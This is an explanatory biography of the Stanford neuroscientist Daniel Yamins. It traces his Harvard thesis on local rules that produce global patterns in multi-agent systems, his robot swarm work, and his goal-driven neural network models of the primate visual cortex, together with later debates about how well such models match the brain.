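# Daniel Yamins's career from Harvard mathematics to the Stanford NeuroAI Lab

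## Who is Daniel Yamins?

Daniel Yamins is a computer scientist and computational neuroscientist at Stanford University, where he is an associate professor of psychology and of computer science and leads the Stanford NeuroAI Lab. He uses artificial neural networks, the kind of software behind image recognition and chatbots, as models of the brain. His best-known result, from his postdoctoral years at MIT, is that a network trained only to name the objects in photographs also predicts surprisingly well how neurons in a monkey's visual system respond to images. That finding became one of the foundations of NeuroAI, the field that uses AI models to explain the brain and findings about the brain to improve AI.

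On his website, Yamins calls the brain "the embodiment of the most beautiful algorithms ever written" and says his group aims to reverse-engineer them. He originally trained in mathematics, and his doctorate dealt with groups of simple interacting units, such as robots or cells.

### From Harvard to Stanford

Yamins earned both his degrees at Harvard, a BA in mathematics and a PhD in applied mathematics, according to the Stanford NeuroAILab's biography of him. His official Stanford University faculty profile, *Daniel Yamins*, gives 2008 as the year of the PhD. In his thesis, *A Theory of Local-to-Global Algorithms for One-Dimensional Spatial Multi-Agent Systems* (2008), he studied how identical units that sense only their near neighbours can form a pattern across the whole group. Neither biography gives a year for the BA.

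After Harvard, Yamins was a postdoctoral researcher in MIT's Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences, in the laboratory of James DiCarlo, a neuroscientist who studies how primates recognise objects. The starting date of this post is also missing, but it must fall between his 2008 doctorate and September 2016, when he moved to Stanford.

Stanford recruited Yamins in the academic year 2014/15, at least a year before he moved there, according to the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Ten Year Report* (2023). Two doctoral students, Chengxu Zhuang and Damian Mrowca, joined his laboratory in the month he opened it.

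He then spent eight years as an assistant professor, the entry rank on the American tenure track. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute still used that title for him in a May 2024 news item about his work. According to Stanford University's *Faculty Milestone Celebration* (2026), he received tenure, a permanent appointment, in the Department of Psychology on September 1, 2024. The entry does not include his new rank, but Nicholas Weiler introduced him as an associate professor in *Building AI simulations of the human brain*, a 2025 podcast episode, and his current profile has the same title. The promotion therefore almost certainly took effect with the tenure. Web pages that still call him an assistant professor are out of date.

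### His posts at Stanford

Yamins belongs to two departments, Psychology in the School of Humanities and Sciences and Computer Science in the School of Engineering. His regular course, on large-scale neural network modelling for neuroscience, has a course number in each. The Stanford NeuroAILab lists doctoral students from computer science as well as applied physics, computational mathematics and the neurosciences programme, several of whom he supervises jointly with other professors.

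Stanford founded the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute in 2013 as the Stanford Neurosciences Institute, to bring brain researchers together with engineers, computer scientists and clinicians. It was renamed in 2018 for the donors Clara Wu Tsai and Joe Tsai. The institute awards grants, runs shared laboratories and trains young researchers. By 2023 more than 600 professors were affiliated with it, but only seven were Faculty Scholars, whom the institute hires itself through broad searches conducted jointly with a department. Yamins and Paul Nuyujukian, who works on brain-machine interfaces, were the first two. According to the institute's *Daniel Yamins*, he is now the Lipschultz Family Faculty Scholar, a named version of the post. The institute also has a consortium developing a predictive model of the human brain, and the institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) refers readers to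 Yamins's newsletter for an account of the modelling method.

The Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory is the university's long-standing centre for AI research, with members who work on vision, language and robotics. Yamins already listed it as an affiliation in his first year at Stanford, on the title slide of his talk *Using Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Deep Neural Networks to Uncover Principles of Brain Representation* (2017), along with the neuroscience institute and his two departments. He has looser ties to Bio-X, Stanford's interdisciplinary life sciences programme, and to the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence.

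### Visual systems and neural networks

Recognising an object is a hard computation, even though it feels effortless. Yamins explains why in *Building richer computational models of visual cognition*, a James S. McDonnell Foundation grant summary. An image reaches the eye as a pattern of light intensities. Nearly all of those intensities change when a face turns, comes closer or moves into shadow, yet two different people can produce nearly identical patterns. Yamins says the things that matter for behaviour are "tangled up" in the raw input, and the brain has to separate them.

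In primates, much of this work happens in the ventral visual stream, a chain of brain areas that runs from the back of the brain forward along its underside. Signals from the eyes first reach the primary visual cortex, or V1, where a typical neuron responds to an edge of one orientation in one small part of the visual field. Signals then pass to areas V2 and V4, whose neurons respond to larger, more complex parts of shapes. The highest stage is the inferior temporal (IT) cortex. An IT neuron may, for example, respond strongly to faces and keep responding when the face shifts or changes size. A researcher can therefore work out which object an animal is looking at far more easily from recordings of a few hundred IT neurons than from the same number of V1 neurons.

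An artificial neural network is a loose mathematical imitation of such a chain. Its basic element is a unit, which takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is a constant, and f is often the rule "replace negative numbers with zero". Suppose a unit receives the brightness of two neighbouring pixels, with weights 1 and −1 and b equal to zero. The output is 0.7 if the brightness values are 0.9 and 0.2, and 0 if both pixels are equally bright. The unit crudely detects edges that go from bright to dark.

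Units are arranged in layers. The first layer receives the pixels, and each later layer receives the outputs of the one before it. A "deep" network has many layers. Convolutional networks, a standard design for images, apply the same small set of weights at every position, so an edge detector that works in one corner of the image works everywhere. The outputs of each layer then form a map of the image. Visual cortex has a similar arrangement, called retinotopy, in which neighbouring neurons respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field.

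Nobody sets the weights by hand. They start at random values, and training adjusts them. A training program feeds in a picture of, say, a cat, compares the network's output with the correct label and expresses the error as a single number, the loss L. Calculus gives the effect of each weight on the loss, and the program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

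where η (eta) is the size of the step. After a great many such corrections the network can classify pictures that were not in the training set.

This procedure needs a human-made label for every picture, which is a problem for modeling how a brain develops, because infants don't learn from millions of labeled photographs. Self-supervised learning takes its training signal from the raw data instead. One version hides part of an image, or the next frame of a video, and the loss measures the error in the network's prediction of what was hidden. Another takes two crops of the same photograph and adjusts the weights so that the network's outputs for them are similar to each other and different from its outputs for other photographs. Large language models also learn mostly by prediction, from text. In his conversation with Weiler, Yamins roughly estimated that they need 10,000 times as much text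 as one person sees in a lifetime.

### The laboratory's two hypotheses

Yamins founded his laboratory on two hypotheses stated on his Stanford University profile. The first is that studying how the brain solves computational problems will lead to better AI algorithms. The second is that better AI algorithms will yield better models of how the brain works.

The claim that AI helps neuroscience has the more direct evidence. Researchers can show the same images to a network and to an animal, then measure how well activity in the network's inner layers predicts the responses of the animal's neurons. A goal-driven model is a network trained for a task and only afterwards compared with brain data in this way. Yamins told Weiler that good AI models are by far the best quantitative models of the brain, and that the best models of its language areas are large language models. He explains this as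 a kind of convergent evolution. Hard tasks have few workable solutions, so a solution that engineers find is likely to resemble the one that evolution found.

It is less clear how much this proves. When Weiler suggested that the network and the brain might be performing similar computations, Yamins would not go that far, because researchers disagree about what "similar" would mean there. He claimed only that the networks predict the measurements. He also expected some mismatch, because evolution and social life shaped the brain over a very long time, while an AI model learns from a narrower set of pressures.

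In his McDonnell summary, Yamins uses a historical example to argue that neuroscience helps AI. Anatomists and physiologists found that the visual system is hierarchical and retinotopic, and those discoveries helped inspire the convolutional networks that transformed computer vision. This example doesn't establish that finer detail about the brain will help again. To find out, researchers have to build another feature of real brains into a network and see whether the network gets better at anything.

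### Grants and awards

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funded an experiment of this kind from 2017 to 2020, with a grant that Grantome lists as $524,779 in total. Neurotree's *Daniel L K Yamins, PhD*, a page in a database that matches scientists with public grants, summarises the plan. The project was to add features of cortical circuits to deep networks for vision, then test both hypotheses by checking whether the networks did better on visual tasks harder than the usual ones and whether they became better models of visual cortex. One of the features was normalisation, in which the activity of other units scales a unit's output up or down. In the brain, this involves interactions between different visual features and different places in the image, which may help separate a scene into its parts.

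Another NSF grant, from 2021 to 2024, funded work on physical scene understanding at several laboratories. When people look at a stack of blocks, they see the objects and also sense what is resting on what and what would happen if somebody pushed the stack. The researchers hypothesised that people do this with a structured mental model that works rather like a video game's physics engine. They proposed to build such models and compare them with standard networks, first on how closely their successes and errors match those of people, then on how well they explain human brain scans and recordings from monkeys.

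The laboratory's biography of Yamins also lists an NSF CAREER award, a grant for early-career faculty. Neurotree does not label either of these two projects as the CAREER award, and the award's year and subject are unknown.

Yamins received $600,000 over six years from the James S. McDonnell Foundation, whose entry for the award doesn't list the year. He proposed to develop more psychologically realistic learning rules, meaning better accounts of how a sensory system improves itself with the data around it. He also wanted models that go beyond naming a single object to represent the relations among many objects in a scene. He would judge a model successful if it matched people in its mistakes as well as its overall accuracy, and also predicted neural responses.

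By 2023, when the Wu Tsai institute mentioned it in its report, Yamins had received a Sloan Research Fellowship, an award for early-career researchers. His fellowship was not tied to a set project. The exact year and amount of his award are uncertain, but Stanford News' *Five Stanford faculty members named 2022 Sloan Research Fellows* (2022) says that year's fellows received $75,000 over two years to spend on research as they wished.

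The biography's phrase "Simons Foundation Investigator" refers to a place in the Simons Collaboration on the Global Brain, a neuroscience programme of that private foundation. The award went to a team of seven that included Yamins, DiCarlo, and J. Anthony Movshon and Eero Simoncelli of New York University. According to the Simons Foundation's *Neural computations for visual form processing and form-based cognition*, the team planned to record from neurons in many areas of the monkey ventral stream. One set of experiments would follow how successive areas build up a representation that allows recognition. The other would examine how the brain uses the same picture for different tasks. For example, a monkey might have to choose between an apple and a banana, and a moment later between fruit and vegetables, while looking at the same images.

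## What did his Harvard doctorate show about local rules and global patterns?

A few hours after fertilisation, stripes of gene activity appear along a fruit fly embryo, marking where the main parts of the adult body will form. The cells all carry the same genetic program, and the stripes arise from interactions between them. In his doctorate, Yamins studied how to design a program that makes a group of identical units, or agents, form a chosen pattern through such interactions.

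According to Yamins's website, Radhika Nagpal and Walter Fontana supervised the dissertation. He and Nagpal published its central results together. In their 2008 conference paper, *Automated Global-to-Local Programming in 1-D Spatial Multi-Agent Systems*, they contrast their question with the usual study of cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that all update by one fixed local rule, as in Conway's Game of Life. Researchers in that field mostly pick a rule and see what patterns come out, while Yamins and Nagpal start from the pattern and look for the rule. This is harder because repeated local interactions often have unpredictable results and some patterns have no rule at all. They also require the rule to work from any starting state and with any order of updates.

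### Agents on a line

Their model is a row of n agents. Each agent has a state from a finite set, such as 0 and 1, and can tell left from right. A configuration is the full list of states, for example 10010110. An agent's radius-r neighbourhood contains the agent itself and every agent at most r places away, for a total of 2r + 1 agents, or fewer near an end of the row.

A local rule F is a look-up table:

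F: neighbourhoods of radius r → states

On its turn, an agent looks up its neighbourhood in the table and adopts the state listed there. All agents use the same table, but those near an end can act differently because their neighbourhoods are shorter. Agents may update one at a time, in groups or all at once. The order only has to be "live", meaning every agent gets infinitely many turns.

A pattern is a set of configurations. The repeating pattern 1000, for instance, consists of 1000, 10001000 and so on. It exists only at lengths divisible by four, and a rule can't add or remove agents, so Yamins and Nagpal consider only the lengths a pattern allows. They call a rule a robust solution if, at each of those lengths, every starting configuration reaches an instance of the pattern and stays there under every live order. Such a rule also repairs damage, since a scrambled line is another starting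 configuration.

Yamins (2007), in *Tutorial Notes*, gives a simple example, the pattern 1010…10. Each agent takes the opposite of its left neighbour's state, and the first agent, which has no left neighbour, always takes 1. This rule needs only radius 1. The first agent never changes after its first turn. The second then settles on 0 at its next turn, the third on 1, and the correct stretch grows until it reaches the right end.

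### Why a pattern must be locally checkable

No agent can see the whole line, so the agents have to recognise a finished pattern from their separate neighbourhoods. This property is local checkability. A local check scheme of radius r marks every possible neighbourhood as acceptable or unacceptable to the agent at its centre. It has to meet two conditions at every length the pattern allows:

1. If all the agents in a line accept their neighbourhoods, the line is an instance of the pattern.
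2. There is at least one configuration in which all the agents accept.

The first condition stops the agents from settling on something wrong, and the second ensures that they have somewhere to settle.

Every solvable pattern has such a scheme. Suppose a rule F of radius r solves the pattern, and let an agent accept its neighbourhood exactly when F would leave its state unchanged. Then all the agents accept if and only if the whole line is frozen under F. The first condition holds because F would never correct a frozen line outside the pattern, yet F works from every starting configuration. The second holds because F always ends in a frozen configuration. A rule that solves a pattern must therefore have a radius at least as large as the smallest radius at which the pattern is checkable.

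Yamins and Nagpal state the first condition for lines of every length. This is slightly more than the argument proves, because a solution may do anything at lengths the pattern does not allow.

The pattern 1000 shows why the radius matters. Its only instance with eight agents is 10001000, so a check scheme must accept every neighbourhood in that line. With radius 1, these include a 0 between two 0s, a 0 with a 1 on its left and a 0 on its right, and the views from the two ends. The incorrect line 10000000 contains only these four neighbourhoods, so its agents would all accept too, which means radius 1 is too small for this pattern.

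With radius 2, an agent sees up to five states and can tell whether a run of zeros is too long. Agents need to accept only the eight neighbourhoods that occur in 10001000. A line that passes must begin with 1000 and can end only after a complete unit. By a similar argument, agents can check any repeating pattern with a radius of at most half the length of its unit, so in principle they can check stripes like those of the fruit fly.

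The "half pattern", in which the left half of the line is 1 and the right half is 0, can't be checked at any radius. With radius 2 and twelve agents, the correct line is 111111000000, and all its agents must accept. Moving the boundary one place to the right gives 111111100000. Every neighbourhood in this wrong line also occurs in the correct one, so its agents accept too. The same argument works for a larger radius if the line is longer. The agents can detect a boundary, but on a long enough line none of them can tell whether it is in the middle.

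### Turning a check into a rule

Local checkability is also sufficient. Yamins and Nagpal prove this by constructing a working rule from any check scheme.

The easier case is a pattern like 1000, where a correct stretch can continue in only one way. An agent looks at the 2r agents on its left, or at all of them if there are fewer. If they form a correct stretch of the pattern, the agent takes the state that continues it; otherwise it keeps its current state. For 1000, r is 2, so each agent looks at up to four others. The table shows the repair of the line 10010110, where the first error is at the fourth agent.

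| Agent taking its turn | States on its left | State it takes | Line afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100, then the end of the line | 0 | 10000110 |
| 5 | 1000 | 1 | 10001110 |
| 6 | 0001 | 0 | 10001010 |
| 7 | 0010 | 0 | 10001000 |

A less helpful order delays the repair but can't prevent it. Suppose agents 6, 7 and 8 go first. Agent 6 has 0010 on its left, which looks like part of a correct pattern, so it takes 0. Agents 7 and 8 continue that pattern, and the line becomes 10010001, with its second unit starting one place too early. When agent 4 gets its turn, it changes to 0. Agent 5 then changes to 1, and agent 8 eventually changes to 0.

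The general proof works the same way. If the first j agents are correct, none of them will change again, because each already has the state that continues the stretch on its left. The next agent becomes correct at its next turn, and a live order guarantees this turn will come.

Other patterns allow a choice. One example is a pattern made of zero or more copies of 100 followed by copies of 1000. After an initial 100, the next state may be 0, which completes a unit of 1000, or 1, which starts another unit. The right choice depends on the length of the line, which the agent making the choice can't see.

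The solution is to try the options in order and go back when one fails. On a line of ten agents, trying 0 first gives 1000 1000 10, which leaves an unfinished unit at the right end. A signal travels back to the latest choice with an untried option, at the fourth agent, and changes the 0 to a 1. The second attempt, 100 1000 100, also fails, so the signal returns to the seventh agent and changes its 0 to a 1. The third attempt, 100 100 1000, fits.

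Yamins and Nagpal describe this mechanism as a "self-organizing Turing machine". A Turing machine is a theoretical computer whose head moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols. Here the line of agents is the tape, and the head is a special state that passes from agent to agent. An agent at the edge of a correct stretch takes this state, and the head then moves right, leaving correct states behind it. It disappears at the right end if the pattern fits. If not, it moves left to an untried option, then moves right again. Several heads may exist at once, but the leftmost eventually overwrites the others.

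The construction uses ten rules. For a pattern with m states and a smallest check radius of r, it needs a radius of 2r + 2 and m + 2 extra states for the heads and their markers. A larger radius can replace the extra states. In the pattern 1000, for example, the runs 11 and 111 never occur in a finished line, so they can mark the head's position.

This search can be slow because the number of arrangements may grow exponentially with the length of the line. Yamins describes a faster rule in his tutorial notes. As the head moves left, it writes complete units from the right end, so an agent at a choice point can work out the remaining length up to a multiple of the unit lengths. Simple arithmetic then shows whether another attempt could fit, and the head skips those that couldn't. With this rule, the time to solve any checkable pattern grows only in proportion to the number of agents.

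Some patterns allow even quicker repairs. Suppose units of four and nine agents can follow each other in any order, and a line of four-agent units contains two stray agents. Four units plus the two strays occupy 18 places, exactly enough for two nine-agent units. The agents can make this replacement locally, so they can repair separate errors at the same time.

### Radius, memory and the compiler

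Yamins and Nagpal show that a designer can trade off memory and radio range, which is useful when a robot has plenty of one but little of the other. The pattern 1000 needs two states and radius 2, whereas 1234, which carries the same information about position, needs four states but only radius 1.

The general method for reducing the radius is to have each agent store copies of other agents' states. For example, if each agent holds one binary digit, checking a repeating pattern of a 1 followed by eight 0s takes radius 4, a view of nine agents. Suppose each agent instead holds three digits, its own and those of the agents three places to its left and right. An agent that sees only its immediate neighbours then has nine digits, covering the same nine positions. The radius falls from 4 to 1, but the number of possible states per agent rises from two to eight.

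To save memory instead, Yamins and Nagpal use a De Bruijn sequence, in which every possible string of a given length occurs exactly once. If the sequence 10111000 repeats, each of its eight three-digit windows is different. An agent that can read three digits can determine its position within the block of eight, even though it stores only one digit. Without this three-digit view, each agent would need eight states.

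Yamins and Nagpal call the combination of these pieces a global-to-local compiler. Just as an ordinary compiler translates a program that people can read into instructions for a machine, theirs translates a description of a pattern into a local rule. The user supplies a few sample configurations, a radius at which to preserve their features, and the maximum range of communication. The compiler collects every neighbourhood in the samples and creates a check scheme that accepts only those. It then reduces the scheme's radius by using more memory until the scheme fits the allowed range, and constructs the rule.

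The samples 100100, 10001000 and 1001000, with a feature radius of 3, are enough to specify copies of 100 followed by copies of 1000. The radius matters, though. From a single sample with three copies of 1000000, a radius of 4 gives the intended repeating pattern, but a radius of 2 gives a different one because the agents cannot check the length of each run of zeros.

Yamins and Nagpal wrote the compiler in Matlab and made the code public. *Engineering Self-Organizing Multi-Agent Systems*, a demonstration paper by Nagpal, Yu and Yamins for the same 2008 conference, describes an interactive version for two-dimensional patterns. Yamins had also worked out how the compiler could accept descriptions in formal logic, but in his tutorial notes he doubted that users would ever find this easier than writing a check scheme directly.

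### The earlier papers and the robot swarm

Yamins began with narrower problems. In *Group control and kernels* (2004), Yamins, Waydo and Khaneja studied "equigrouping", in which agents on a line or circle must gather into groups of equal size. They found that deterministic rules can do this on a line but not on a circle, while simple rules that use chance can do it on a circle but not on a line. In the first part of *Towards a theory of "local to global" in distributed multi-agent systems* (2005), Yamins characterised all solutions to the problem and found infinitely many that differ substantially. The second part put equigrouping, flocking, the labelling of positions and the spatial arrangement of mobile agents into a common mathematical framework. The Stanford NeuroAI Lab's publication list also includes a 2006 paper on one-dimensional patterns, the subject he then developed in his thesis.

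He also worked with real robots. In *Dynamic Task Assignment in Robot Swarms* (2005), James McLurkin, then at MIT, and Yamins asked how a swarm can divide itself among tasks in fixed proportions, such as one sixth, one third and one half, and restore those proportions when robots join or leave. They compared four algorithms. The resources these algorithms need depend partly on the network's diameter, which is the largest number of steps a message needs between any two robots.

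| Algorithm | How robots get their tasks | Time | Messages per robot in each cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-Choice | Each picks at random, using the target proportions | Constant | None |
| Extreme-Comm | Each compiles a list of all robots and uses its own place in it | Grows with diameter | Grows with number of robots |
| Card-Dealer's | One robot at a time, in order of identification number | Grows with number of robots × diameter | Constant |
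| Tree-Recolor | One robot receives totals from the others and sends back corrections | Grows with diameter | Grows with number of tasks |

Random choice works well in very large groups but is risky in small ones. With 40 robots, a task that should get 5% of them has a nearly 13% chance of getting none.

McLurkin and Yamins tested the other three algorithms on groups of up to 25 SwarmBots, mobile robots about 13 centimetres on a side. They ran each algorithm eight times with 18 robots. Extreme-Comm was the fastest, and both it and Card-Dealer's reached the exact target every time. Card-Dealer's took 53 seconds on average. Tree-Recolor should have been faster than Card-Dealer's, and some runs took only 21 seconds, but it was slower on average because lost messages gave the coordinating robot wrong totals. Extreme-Comm nearly exhausted the available bandwidth with 25 robots.

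Unlike the agents in the thesis, each robot had a unique number and enough memory to list the whole swarm, so the robots could use local messages to gather global information. In the thesis, Yamins studies what agents can still do when they are identical and their memory stays fixed however large the group becomes.

### How far the results reach

The half pattern is impossible only because the agents' memory is fixed. If memory could grow with the line, agents could number themselves from the left end, each adding one to its left neighbour's number. They could also count from the right, and each agent could then compare its two numbers to tell which half it is in.

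The model also leaves out much of what happens in an embryo. Its agents can't move, divide or die, and the constructions require every agent to distinguish left from right. If the pattern can't form on a line of a given length, the searching rule never settles. Yamins and Nagpal ran a compiled rule on a simulated ellipsoid and obtained bands like those of the fly, which vary mainly along the embryo's long axis. The simulation shows that a local rule can make such stripes, but it isn't evidence that fly cells use the same mechanism.

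Half of the main result extends directly to surfaces and solids, because the proof that a solvable pattern must be checkable doesn't depend on the agents being in a line. The other half, constructing the rule, is harder to extend because a head that moves along a line has to become a wavefront that spreads through space. Yamins and Nagpal refer to the thesis for this approach, and in 2008 they still planned to build a general compiler from it. Yamins later turned to neuroscience, but he writes on his website that he would "love to get back to these questions" someday.

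## How did he come to model the brain at MIT?

The first entry on Yamins's publication list after his thesis, *StarFlow* (Angelino, Yamins and Seltzer, 2010), is about data-analysis software, not the brain. StarFlow is for people who analyse data with many small scripts. One script might clean a file of measurements, a second compute averages and a third draw a chart. If somebody corrects the measurements, the averages and chart are out of date, and it is easy to forget which scripts to run again. StarFlow maps these dependencies and carries a change through every step that relies on it. Angelino and colleagues also used it to run complex analyses in parallel on cloud computers.

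The publication list on the Stanford NeuroAI Lab's website has no entries for 2011 or 2012. In 2013 Yamins published three papers on vision, two of them with DiCarlo. In his 2025 conversation with Weiler, he gave no reason for changing fields, so his motive is unclear.

Yamins wrote the third of these papers, *Making a Science of Model Search*, with James Bergstra and David Cox. Training sets a network's weights, but researchers must first choose other settings, such as the number of layers and the size of the image patch each unit sees. When they tune these settings by hand, a new design can outperform others merely because its inventor spent longer tuning it. Bergstra, Yamins and Cox automated the search, over hundreds of settings at once. Trying every combination would be impractical, since even ten settings with ten values each allow ten billion combinations. In DiCarlo's laboratory,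 Yamins used automated search to look for models of the brain.

### The goal-driven method

Neuroscientists already had good models of V1, whose neurons respond roughly like edge detectors, but V4 and IT had resisted them. One common approach was to guess what kind of shape drives a neuron, such as a curve, and fit a formula to its responses. Such formulas had limited success with general images. Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, started from the job that the ventral stream does. Their method has four steps:

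1. Search a large family of networks for one that recognises objects well, without using any brain recordings.
2. Freeze that network.
3. Show the same images to the network and to an animal. For each recording site in the brain, find the weighted sum of the network's units that best matches the site's responses to some of the images.
4. Use this weighted sum to predict the site's responses to the remaining images, and compare the predictions with the recordings.

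For an image x, the prediction is

r(x) = a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x) + … + aₖuₖ(x) + c

where the u's are the outputs of the units in one layer. Only the a's and the constant c come from neural data. The method needs some step like this because no single unit is the known counterpart of a particular neuron. The formula can remix a layer's features but can't compute more complicated ones, so a good prediction has to draw on features the network already has.

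A neuron's response to the same picture varies from one showing to the next, and no model can predict that noise. The researchers therefore scored each model only on the variance that repeats across showings. If 60% of the variance at a site is repeatable, a model that explains 30% of the total variance scores 50%. A model's score for a brain area is the median of its scores at the sites there.

### The 2014 experiment

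The test set had 5,760 images of 64 computer-rendered objects in eight categories: animals, boats, cars, chairs, faces, fruits, planes and tables. Each object appeared against an unrelated natural scene, so the background did not help identify it. In the hardest images, the objects varied widely in orientation, size and position. Two rhesus macaques saw each image for 100 milliseconds while electrodes recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4. The response to an image was the average firing rate from 70 to 170 milliseconds after the image appeared.

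The team first tested nearly 6,000 small networks, each with one to three layers and 57 adjustable settings. They drew the weights at random, from ranges that some of the settings specified, and trained only a simple classifier on top. Networks that recognised objects better also tended to predict IT better, with a correlation of 0.55 among randomly chosen designs and 0.78 among designs optimised for recognition. The best recognisers predicted IT as well as networks that the team had selected for predicting IT. No single setting correlated with IT prediction nearly as strongly as recognition performance did.

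If this trend continued, a network as good as a person should predict IT better still. To build one, the researchers used a procedure they call hierarchical modular optimisation, which searches for networks that complement each other and combines them. They ran it on images with different objects, categories and backgrounds from the test images, which produced a four-layer network with 1,250 outputs. On the test images, the network was as accurate as a classifier that read the IT recordings. That classifier matched human volunteers at every level of difficulty, while one that read the V4 recordings matched them only on the easy images.

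The network's top layer explained 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT, nearly twice as much as the best comparison model. Its third layer explained 51.7% in V4, more than the top or bottom layer.

| Model | What it represents | Fit to IT | Fit to V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 network, best layer | Features from the search for good recognition | 48.5% | 51.7% |
| V2-like model | Combinations of edge detectors | About the same as HMAX | 34.1% |
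| HMAX | An earlier hierarchical model of the ventral stream | Better than the V1-like model | Below the V2-like model |
| V1-like model | Edge detectors | Below HMAX | Below the V2-like model |
| Ideal observer | The correct category of every object | Above chance, but well below the network | Practically nothing |

The network predicted IT neurons better than the ideal observer, a model with perfect category labels, so these neurons must do more than signal categories. Categories are even less likely to explain the V4 result, because V4 neurons show little preference for them. A middle layer of the network came to resemble V4, a middle stage of the brain's visual system, even though the search had rewarded only the network's final answers.

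Yamins and colleagues also compared whole populations of neurons, using a table of how differently the neurons respond to each pair of images. The network's predictions of this table came close to the limit set by noise, and they were also good for objects and categories left out of the fitting. The team inferred that much of the unexplained half of the variation in neural responses might not matter for recognition.

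In 2014, Yamins co-authored *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, which supported the comparison between networks and IT.

However, one average firing rate per image is a coarse measure. *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate*, a 2026 news report in The Transmitter, describes later recordings in which macaque face cells first respond to any object, then quickly switch to responding only to faces. An average can hide this switch, which ordinary networks lack because their units keep the same tuning.

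### From objects to position and sound

In 2016 Hong, Yamins, Majaj and DiCarlo reported in *Nature Neuroscience* that explicit information about an object's position, size, pose and other properties unrelated to category increases along the ventral stream. The stream therefore doesn't seem to discard a car's position in order to recognise it anywhere in view, and the inferior temporal (IT) cortex represents more about an object than its category.

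That left open whether IT encodes where an object falls on the retina or where the animal perceives it. Kar (2026), in *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks*, separated the two with the motion aftereffect, an illusion in which a stationary object seems shifted after prolonged exposure to movement, although its image on the retina is unchanged. The position signals in macaque IT shifted in the same way as people's reports. Standard networks encoded the object's position accurately but showed no shift.

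Yamins and DiCarlo set out the general approach in a 2016 review, *Using goal-driven deep learning models to understand sensory cortex*. By then Yamins was already applying the method beyond vision, to hearing, with Alexander Kell and Josh McDermott. They presented early results from speech-trained networks at conferences in 2015. In a 2018 *Neuron* paper with two co-authors, they reported that a network optimised for auditory tasks reproduced human listening behaviour and predicted brain responses. The comparison also revealed a hierarchy in auditory cortex, so the method had now produced similar results for hearing and vision.

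### Why would a network resemble a brain?

Yamins's explanation, convergent evolution, depends on hard tasks having few workable solutions. If he is right, a match between a network and a brain area helps explain why the area is the way it is, since the area's neurons behave as if optimised for the network's task.

The 2014 data support a qualified version of this. The ideal observer solves the task perfectly but predicts IT poorly, so performance alone isn't enough to match IT. Networks that have the right kind of layered design but perform poorly don't match it either. There may be few solutions within a family of brain-like designs, even if there are many outside it.

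In 2024, Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed a bolder version of the idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They propose that networks trained on large and diverse data converge on the same internal representations, and they speculate that the visual brain shares them. If so, AI should become more brain-like as it improves. Mineault's *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (2026) collects evidence that it doesn't. Networks still explain only about half the variance in IT neurons' responses, and scores have barely changed in ten years. Linsley, Feng and Serre found in 2025 that among networks above about 70% accuracy on a standard image test, the more accurate ones explain IT less well. Gokce and Schrimpf found that with more training data, networks keep behaving more like people, but their fit to neural data levels off.

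The relationship that made the 2014 study famous therefore held for the networks of its time but not for stronger ones. Mineault also describes a test in which Muzellec and Kar reversed the comparison, predicting a network's units from neurons. This is harder than predicting neurons from the network, which suggests that networks contain many features the brain lacks.

The choice of training task may be part of the problem. In *Primate vision reveals a missing principle for robust dynamic AI*, Kar (2026) compared how macaque IT and many networks respond to moving objects. Among the video models, those trained to predict how a scene will unfold came closest to IT, ahead of those trained to recognise things. But none reproduced the shift in IT responses, which are dominated by an object's appearance at first and later encode its motion regardless of appearance.

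### Equal scores, different models

Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, compared nine network designs with human brain scans. All nine predicted the scans well once they were trained on a task and fitted to the brain data. Convergence would explain this, because if there are few solutions, different designs should converge on similar ones. But the test may not be sensitive enough to tell the networks apart.

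Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, a co-author of that study, explains one remedy in the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026). Ordinary handwritten digits don't help researchers choose between good models, because people and models all read them almost perfectly. Researchers can instead generate an ambiguous digit that one model classifies as a 3 and another as a 7, then ask people what they see.

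Another remedy is to use a model to control neurons. In 2019 MIT News reported that neuroscientists there had used their best model of the visual system to design images that drove chosen neurons to very high activity. In a 2025 study from DiCarlo's laboratory, *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues tried to steer groups of IT neurons by altering natural images. Success at this is better evidence for a model than a good score on photographs, because the images are based on the model's predictions of what the neurons respond to.

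*Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (Kempner Institute, October 2026) describes how a Harvard group compared models by testing how well they could control neurons. The researchers had leading models generate series of images, with each series meant to move a neuron through 11 firing rates, some far outside its normal range. They showed the images to monkeys while recording from the neurons. Models that had seemed equally good at predicting brain activity differed in how well they could control it.

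A smaller study by the same group gives an idea of the size of such differences. *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared an ordinary version of one standard network with a robust version, which had undergone adversarial training to make it resistant to small image changes designed to fool it. Both versions predicted neural responses to natural images about equally well. The researchers then used each version to alter ten photographs in steps to raise or lower the firing at five recording sites. The average correlation between intended and actual firing was 0.86 for the robust version and 0.47 for the ordinary one in the first monkey, and 0.71 and 0.31 in the second. The robust version tended to change the contours of faces, while the ordinary one relied more on textures such as hair and fur.

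A model can predict brain responses well but control them poorly. In *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026) trace this problem to the fitting step. Prediction depends on the sum w·x, where x is the list of an image's features and w is the list of fitted weights, while control means changing the image in the direction of w. Natural images vary a lot in some features and very little in others, such as fine detail, and a wrong weight on a feature that hardly varies barely affects prediction.

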